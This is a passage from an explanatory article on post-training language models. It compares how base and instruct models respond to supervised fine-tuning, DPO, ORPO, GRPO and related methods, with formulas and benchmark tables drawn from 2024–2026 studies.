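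In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had no such success with Qwen3-8B-Base. The model had to turn a description of a business problem, such as how much of each product a factory should make, into equations and a program that finds the best solution. It could run code, read the output and revise its work over up to eight turns. It earned 0.1 points if the tags around tool output appeared in the transcript, 0.2 for a final program in the required format, and 1 if that program gave the right value.

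The base model struggled with the format from the start, and its reward began to fall after about 60 steps. The researchers conclude that a base model needs SFT first for this task. The same method raised the post-trained Qwen3-8B's average from 23.0 to 67.7.

The evidence for the collapse is a single reward curve from one run. The researchers also didn't test the remedy, since they never ran SFT on this base model and then repeated the reinforcement learning. They did test SFT on a 4-billion-parameter instruct model, where it made almost no difference. That model averaged 70.4 after reinforcement learning alone and 69.6 after SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

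The same base model may have succeeded in one study and failed in the other because one output format had more requirements. Zeng and colleagues asked for reasoning in one pair of tags and an answer in another. *PEARL* required the model to open a code block correctly, close it, use the program's output, decide whether to continue, and finally present equations and working code in a particular layout. If a model gets each of five such steps right 60% of the time, it gets all of them right less than 8% of the time. The training problems, rewards and group sizes also differed, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

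### When the base and instruct versions finish together

In *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the base and instruct versions of three models with the same method on the same data, a comparison most zero RL studies lack. The task was to answer personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, in a way that suited the person asking. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with a plain prompt before training and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

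| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.457 | 0.383 | 0.450 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.536 | 0.575 | 0.546 | 0.579 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.526 | 0.607 | 0.519 | 0.595 |

The two versions of each model ended within about 2% of each other, but it is less clear which was ahead. According to the paper's discussion, the instruct versions finished slightly higher, but the base version scored higher here for Qwen and Mistral. Another table in the paper lists Gemma's base version at 0.585, which would put it ahead as well. The instruct versions learned faster and had higher rewards early in training.

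The base versions already scored about as well as the instruct versions before training, which makes the near tie less surprising. All three base models are recent enough to have trained on plenty of assistant-style text. The outcome might have been different if they had initially repeated the question instead of answering it.

The scoring also suited a model that started out weak. A language model judge scored each answer on several aspects of what the person wanted, and the reward was based on the average. Two mediocre answers rarely get exactly the same average, so almost every group provides a training signal. With right-or-wrong scoring in mathematics, a group of eight mediocre answers usually provides none. However, the same judge also scored the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases.

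### Coverage

All of these results depend on how often the starting model produces something worth reinforcing. Theorists call this coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π\* is the model that training is supposed to reach, π_ref is the starting model, and the average also runs over prompts *x*. The coefficient is large if the target often gives responses that the starting model almost never gives. Suppose the only aim is to answer correctly, and the starting model does so with probability *p*. The target closest to the starting model drops the incorrect responses and keeps the correct ones in their existing proportions, so each correct response becomes 1/*p* times as likely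 and the coefficient is 1/*p*. In the example about formats, the coefficient is 50 for the model rewarded on 2% of its responses and about 2.6 for the model rewarded on 38%.

Their main result is a lower bound on computing time. If an algorithm can learn about the starting model only by sampling from it, the time it needs grows at least as fast as the coverage coefficient in the worst case. No cleverer way of choosing which responses to try can avoid this. They also give an algorithm that is efficient when coverage is good. The proofs concern a simplified kind of language model, so they don't predict how many steps a real run will take, but they do rule out a general fix for a starting model that produces almost no good responses.

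When each response either succeeds or fails, a low starting success rate slows early learning. If training follows the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of success is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This is 0.020 when *p* is 2% and 0.236 when it is 38%, so the model with the higher success rate learns about twelve times as fast at first. Larger groups help, but they require more sampling. At a 2% success rate, doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses raises the share of groups with at least one success from 15% to 28%, but also doubles the compute used for sampling.

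*The Coverage Principle* (2025), from another team that includes Foster, asks how pretraining produces coverage in the first place. It counts the share of responses in the data that the model makes at least *N* times less likely than they should be. These are the responses that someone would probably miss by sampling about *N* times and keeping the best. A simple inequality relates this share to the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is the part of the pretraining loss that better training could remove:

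$$\text{share missed} \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\ln N - 1 + 1/N}$$

For a 20-token answer with a divergence of 0.05 per token, the total divergence is 1, and with 1,000 samples the model misses at most 17% of such responses. For a 1,000-token solution with the same divergence per token, the total is 50, and the bound is uninformative unless *N* exceeds 10²². A model's loss alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it can start reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems. However, the paper's main theorem shows that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss, and that the improvement in coverage doesn't depend on length in the same way.

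Coverage depends on both the model and the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0 with R1-Zero's template and 38.2 without it. These scores came from greedy decoding, which doesn't measure coverage directly because a correct answer can have a reasonable probability without ever being the top choice. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how often at least one of eight sampled responses was correct. All their models had some successes with a suitable template, and the Qwen2.5 models had the most. When successes are rare, this measure is almost the same as the share of groups with mixed scores, so it can predict with little compute whether zero RL will have a learning signal.

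### Why a bad start hurts DPO more

In the earlier example, DPO left a base model far more likely to echo the prompt than to answer it, because no training pair included the echo. GRPO trains on the model's own responses. If the echo is the most common response, it will appear in almost every group and lose probability whenever another response in the group scores higher.

GRPO's training signal also lasts longer than DPO's. DPO soon gives a pair almost no weight, even if the model's behaviour has hardly changed. GRPO continues to use a problem as long as some responses succeed and others fail. As successes become more common, more groups become useful, so training that starts slowly can speed up by itself. In the format example, the share of useful groups would rise from 15% towards 98%.

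GRPO shares one weakness with DPO. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so an opening that all eight responses share gets no net gradient, apart from the effect of dividing by length. When DPO uses preference pairs from another model, the same cancellation can prevent a base model from learning to write "Step 1:" at all. It does no harm when the responses are the model's own, because the model already writes any opening they all share.

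None of this requires a program that checks answers, but such a program makes it safe to continue training for thousands of steps. Repeated sampling efficiently finds a reward model's mistakes, as the runaway lengths in the conversation-only run showed. A base model may be especially exposed to this problem because its early responses can be very different from the assistant-style text that reward models usually train on. A strong KL penalty could limit the problem, but it would also keep the model close to the behaviour that developers want to change.

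A reliable checker can't help if no response ever passes. If the starting model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a group of eight responses has about one chance in 12,500 of containing a success. Offline data have the advantage that a person or a stronger model can write a response the base model would never have sampled. DPO makes poor use of such a response, but SFT directly raises its probability. Even a small increase at every token can make a success that would never have appeared in training appear once every few groups.

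## How much supervised fine-tuning is needed first, and what does it cost?

SFT can make good responses common enough for later methods to work with, and it may not take much. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, using under 10% of the examples for SFT made a large difference in mathematics. More SFT requires more data and compute, and can make the model gain less from the next stage. Anyone starting from a base model has to decide how much SFT to run, and whether a method that needs less data or compute would be enough.

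### Eight wrong sums

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* tested how small the SFT stage can be. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on between 8 and 256 "form-only" examples. Each example contained an addition problem with two numbers, one line of reasoning between tags, and the answer after a row of hash signs. In some sets the sums were deliberately wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The researchers then ran GRPO on GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

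| SFT before GRPO | Solved after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| 8 correct sums | 60.93% |
| 8 wrong sums | 69.30% |

The model can't have learned arithmetic from wrong sums, so the benefit must have come from the layout. The grading program accepted only answers after the hash signs. Given 32 attempts at each problem, the model without SFT still solved 80.1%, and no other model beat it by ten points or more.

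There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should work better than correct ones, so the eight-point gap between them may be noise. The wrong sums' lead over full SFT is about as large, so it is weak evidence by itself, but nearly all of the other form-only sets also beat full SFT. The researchers estimate that SFT takes 7 to 26 seconds of GPU time on a form-only set and almost two hours on a full one.

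A set of eight math problems like this closes only the gap in layout. It presumably wouldn't teach a base model an unrelated task, such as writing a thank-you card. It worked on a small model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics in question-and-answer form, and the task had one simple layout.

### Adding preferences to the SFT loss

Developers can also merge SFT with preference optimisation. *ORPO* (2024), short for odds ratio preference optimisation, trains on preference pairs and adds a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen response:

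$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

Here *P* is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so a response isn't penalized just for being long, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. Suppose *P* is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.6 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 1.5, and the preference term is ln(1 + 1.5) = 0.92 before weighting. The SFT loss per token is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If λ is 0.1, the preference term adds only 0.09, so most of the loss still comes from the SFT term.

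ORPO's SFT term avoids two of the problems that DPO has with base models. It also trains the opening that the chosen and rejected responses share, and its gradient stays large while the chosen response is improbable. ORPO needs no reference model, which saves memory.

Two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained with ORPO scored 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench, and 11.33% and 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr, trained in separate SFT and DPO stages, scored 7.00 on MT-Bench. These scores come from separate studies, but they suggest that one combined stage can do about as well as two. In the ORPO paper, a reward model consistently scored ORPO's responses higher than those of models trained with SFT or with reinforcement learning from human feedback. ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size.

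ORPO therefore trains the model on both format and preferences. It removes a training stage but still requires SFT data, because the model imitates every chosen response.

### Moving a prompt into the model

A base model can often act as an assistant if its prompt shows it how, as URIAL did with three example answers. Context distillation trains the model to behave this way without the prompt. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote a long prompt of conversations with a helpful assistant, and trained the model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it gave with it:

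$$L = \text{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the model in training. If the prompt raises the chance of stopping after a complete answer from 1% to 90%, the model learns to stop there without the prompt. A simpler version is to sample responses with the prompt in place and then run ordinary SFT on them with the prompt removed.

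This closes much of the gap in format, and people only have to write the prompt. It can't add abilities that the prompted model lacks, and responses from a single model may lack variety, as they seemed to in the GRAPE experiments.

Apertus 1.5 uses a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), at the end of post-training. The model responds to a prompt, and a judge model writes feedback on how the response could better follow the project's published charter of values. The program then adds this feedback to the prompt, recomputes the probabilities the model assigns to the original response, and trains the model to match them when the feedback is absent. Xu and colleagues needed only 8,354 prompts and 117 training steps. But the model must already be able to use written feedback, so SDPO probably couldn't replace SFT on a base model.

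### Turning SFT data into a reward

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, kept the SFT dataset but replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. An embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, then compares each response *y* with the dataset's response *y*\*:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

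The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is close to 1 if the texts have similar meanings. It varies continuously, like the judge's average scores in Amirizaniani and colleagues' experiments, and that should help a weak starting model.

However, a response can be similar in meaning to the reference answer and still be wrong. A solution that ends in $94 probably scores almost as high as one that ends in $104. The smaller of the two embedding models also processes only the first 512 tokens, so if a response answers the question and then rambles, anything past that point doesn't lower its similarity score. The researchers added a penalty for long repeated passages, which would catch loops but not a list of new questions.

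The paper doesn't make it entirely clear which checkpoints the experiments started from. It calls them base models throughout and lists Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, but also states that the researchers adopted the instruct versions "for consistency in prompt formatting". The researchers may have used the base models with the instruct versions' chat templates. The Llama model's TruthfulQA score before training supports this reading, since it was 45.23, close to the 44.2 that Xu and colleagues measured for the base version. If the experiments started from instruct models instead, the results show little about replacing SFT.

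On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.01% after SFT, 26.34% after RLSR and 30.73% after both. The other benchmarks show where each method reduced performance. The next table gives scores after training on 100,000 examples from a Tülu dataset, with the smaller embedding model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and HumanEval tests short Python programs.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
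|---|---|---|
| None | 32.95 | 56.71 |
| SFT | 23.11 | 65.24 |
| RLSR | 32.72 | 56.71 |
| SFT, then RLSR | 24.26 | 66.46 |

SFT lowered one score by almost ten points and raised the other by almost nine, while RLSR alone left both nearly unchanged. Running RLSR after SFT recovered little of the drop. Part of the difference may come from the size of the updates, since the learning rate for SFT was 10 to 30 times that for RLSR.

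### When a better SFT score leads to a worse model

Starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model with the highest benchmark score, as developers often do, can be a mistake because GRPO needs groups of responses with mixed scores.

Suppose two models each get 40% of their attempts right. The first always solves the same 40% of the problems and fails the rest, while the second has a 40% chance of solving each problem. With groups of eight attempts per problem, the first model never produces a group with both right and wrong answers, so it learns nothing. About 98% of the second model's groups are mixed. SFT can move a model towards the first case by making its responses to each problem more alike.

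Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* responses is correct, shows the difference. If a model gives *c* correct responses out of *n* samples for a problem, the estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and researchers average it over problems. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 samples contributes only 0.016 to Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but 0.69 to Pass@64. The two models in the example both have a Pass@1 of 0.4, but their Pass@64 is 0.4 and almost 1.

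In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well such measures predict the result of reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours, and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of Llama runs, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with final accuracy, where 1 means the measure ranks the SFT models in the order of their final accuracy.

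| What differed in the SFT stage | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

SFT scores were especially misleading in two cases. Eight passes through the same data gave a higher SFT score than two, but a worse model after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest examples raised SFT scores quickly, but the final models were worse than those trained on a random selection. Some repetition did help in most experiments, where two passes through half the data worked better than one pass through all of it, both before and after reinforcement learning.

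Loss on held-out SFT examples was also a good predictor of gains from reinforcement learning when models differed only in the number of SFT examples and passes. Models whose held-out loss had risen gained less. This suggests that a model like InstructGPT's SFT version, which OpenAI trained well past the point where held-out loss began to rise, could be a poor starting point for GRPO, at least in mathematics.

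Both models in the table were already instruction-tuned, so "SFT" here means additional training on reasoning. The evidence on skipping SFT comes from a base model, Qwen3-4B. More SFT examples substantially raised its accuracy before reinforcement learning but made no difference to its accuracy after reinforcement learning, and repeated passes lowered its final accuracy. These results may not apply to older base models, which saw less instruction data in pretraining.

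In the form-only study, SFT scores were even less related to final scores. The study also included SFT on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors, in 361 combinations of error type, position and frequency. Average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% with correct data to 13.80% when every example was corrupted, but GRPO raised it to about 60% each time. The correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO was close to zero. However, even the worst of these models finished only 1.83 points below the one trained on correct solutions, so there was little variation in final scores to predict.

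Xu and colleagues found a case where a better SFT model did stay ahead after reinforcement learning. They compared two versions of Apertus 1.5 8B, one fine-tuned on text with reasoning traces and the other on the same text plus image and audio data that also included reasoning traces. The second version started ahead in mathematics, gained more from reinforcement learning on text, and kept its lead on other reasoning tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers consider the effect of reasoning SFT on later reinforcement learning unsettled.

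### Mixing expert answers into reinforcement learning

Instead of choosing when to switch from SFT to reinforcement learning, a developer can do both at once. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, proposed a method called CHORD, which combines the two losses:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Setting μ to 1 and later to 0 gives the usual two stages. One version of CHORD lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 instead.

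The researchers designed CHORD for instruct models, which can lose accuracy when fine-tuned on expert answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on competition problems fell at first, then rose above its starting level, and finally fell slightly. They attribute the first drop to a mismatch in style, as R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens and the model's own averaged 659. They attribute the last drop to overfitting, which they say also limits exploration by making responses less varied.

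With μ fixed at 0.1, a base model's reward rose steadily, without the instability that instruct models can show under similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't settled on one way of answering, so an expert's style has little to conflict with. An instruct model already gives most of its probability to its own style, so fitting the expert's can require large, disruptive updates. The evidence is a comparison of reward curves, and a steadier rise doesn't necessarily lead to a better model. The researchers also consider base models unsuitable for learning to use tools, because such models usually can't follow the necessary instructions.

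The other version of CHORD reduces the disruption by weighting each expert token by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's current probability for that token. The weight is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. This may suit instruct models much better than base models. If a base model gives the end token a probability of 0.0005, that token gets about 1/500 of the maximum weight, even though stopping is one of the main things the model has to learn.

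The next table compares the methods on two mathematics competitions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on tool use with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. "Light" SFT is one pass through the data, and "best" SFT is the checkpoint with the highest test score.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 46.2 |
| Light SFT | 42.5 | 7.8 | 34.0 |
| Best SFT | 55.9 | 15.2 | 69.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 8.5 | 77.1 |
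| Light SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 | 11.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 16.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD with token weights | 62.5 | 17.2 | 78.5 |

More SFT clearly helped in mathematics, where the model had to learn a longer style of reasoning. In tool use, reinforcement learning reached about the same score with or without the extra SFT. Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker expert for tool use, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose style is closer to the Llama model's. SFT on Qwen's answers followed by reinforcement learning scored 77.7, compared with 76.1 when the SFT used R1's answers. As in the GRAPE experiments, answers that suited the model worked better than answers from the strongest source.

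### What developers run in 2026

Developers of general assistants still use far more than eight examples. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues ran SFT on about 3.7 million text conversations and a much larger set of image data, which came to roughly 159 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model. They followed this with SFT on long inputs, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and DPO. The smaller model also went through the SDPO stage.

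The long-input stage repairs damage from the main SFT stage, which used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. The main stage lowered the smaller model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, from 54.8 to 8.3 on inputs of 262,144 tokens. It did not affect performance on short inputs.

Xu and colleagues also limited the reasoning in their SFT data. They trained a preliminary model without reasoning traces and gave it eight attempts at each prompt with a checkable answer. They added a verified trace from a stronger model to the prompts it failed every time and kept the others without traces. They limited traces because traces had mixed effects in their tests. With thinking switched on, traces raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning fell into repetition.

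Their experiments on the later stages all start from the same SFT version of the smaller model. Multi-IF is a multi-turn version of IFEval. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses from other models, while online DPO uses new responses from the model being trained.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
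| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

These results support using both reinforcement learning and online DPO, but not in a particular order, because the table has no row with DPO first. Xu and colleagues have evidence that DPO is useful as a later stage. In the 70-billion-parameter model, responses averaged 253 tokens after reinforcement learning and 495 after DPO, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. They ran offline DPO before online DPO on this model because online DPO alone had made its responses short and brittle.

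Ai2 uses a different order. Its Olmo 3 reasoning models go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3 did.

Both developers put SFT first, but the Apertus comparisons don't test that choice because every row starts after SFT. The usual reasons for starting with SFT are practical. An SFT model can write the responses for preference pairs and serve as the reference model, as InstructGPT's did. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about training language models, points out that it already follows the chat template and gives developers a baseline for measuring what the next stage improves or damages. These reasons don't make the order compulsory. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter experiment, reinforcement learning came before SFT.
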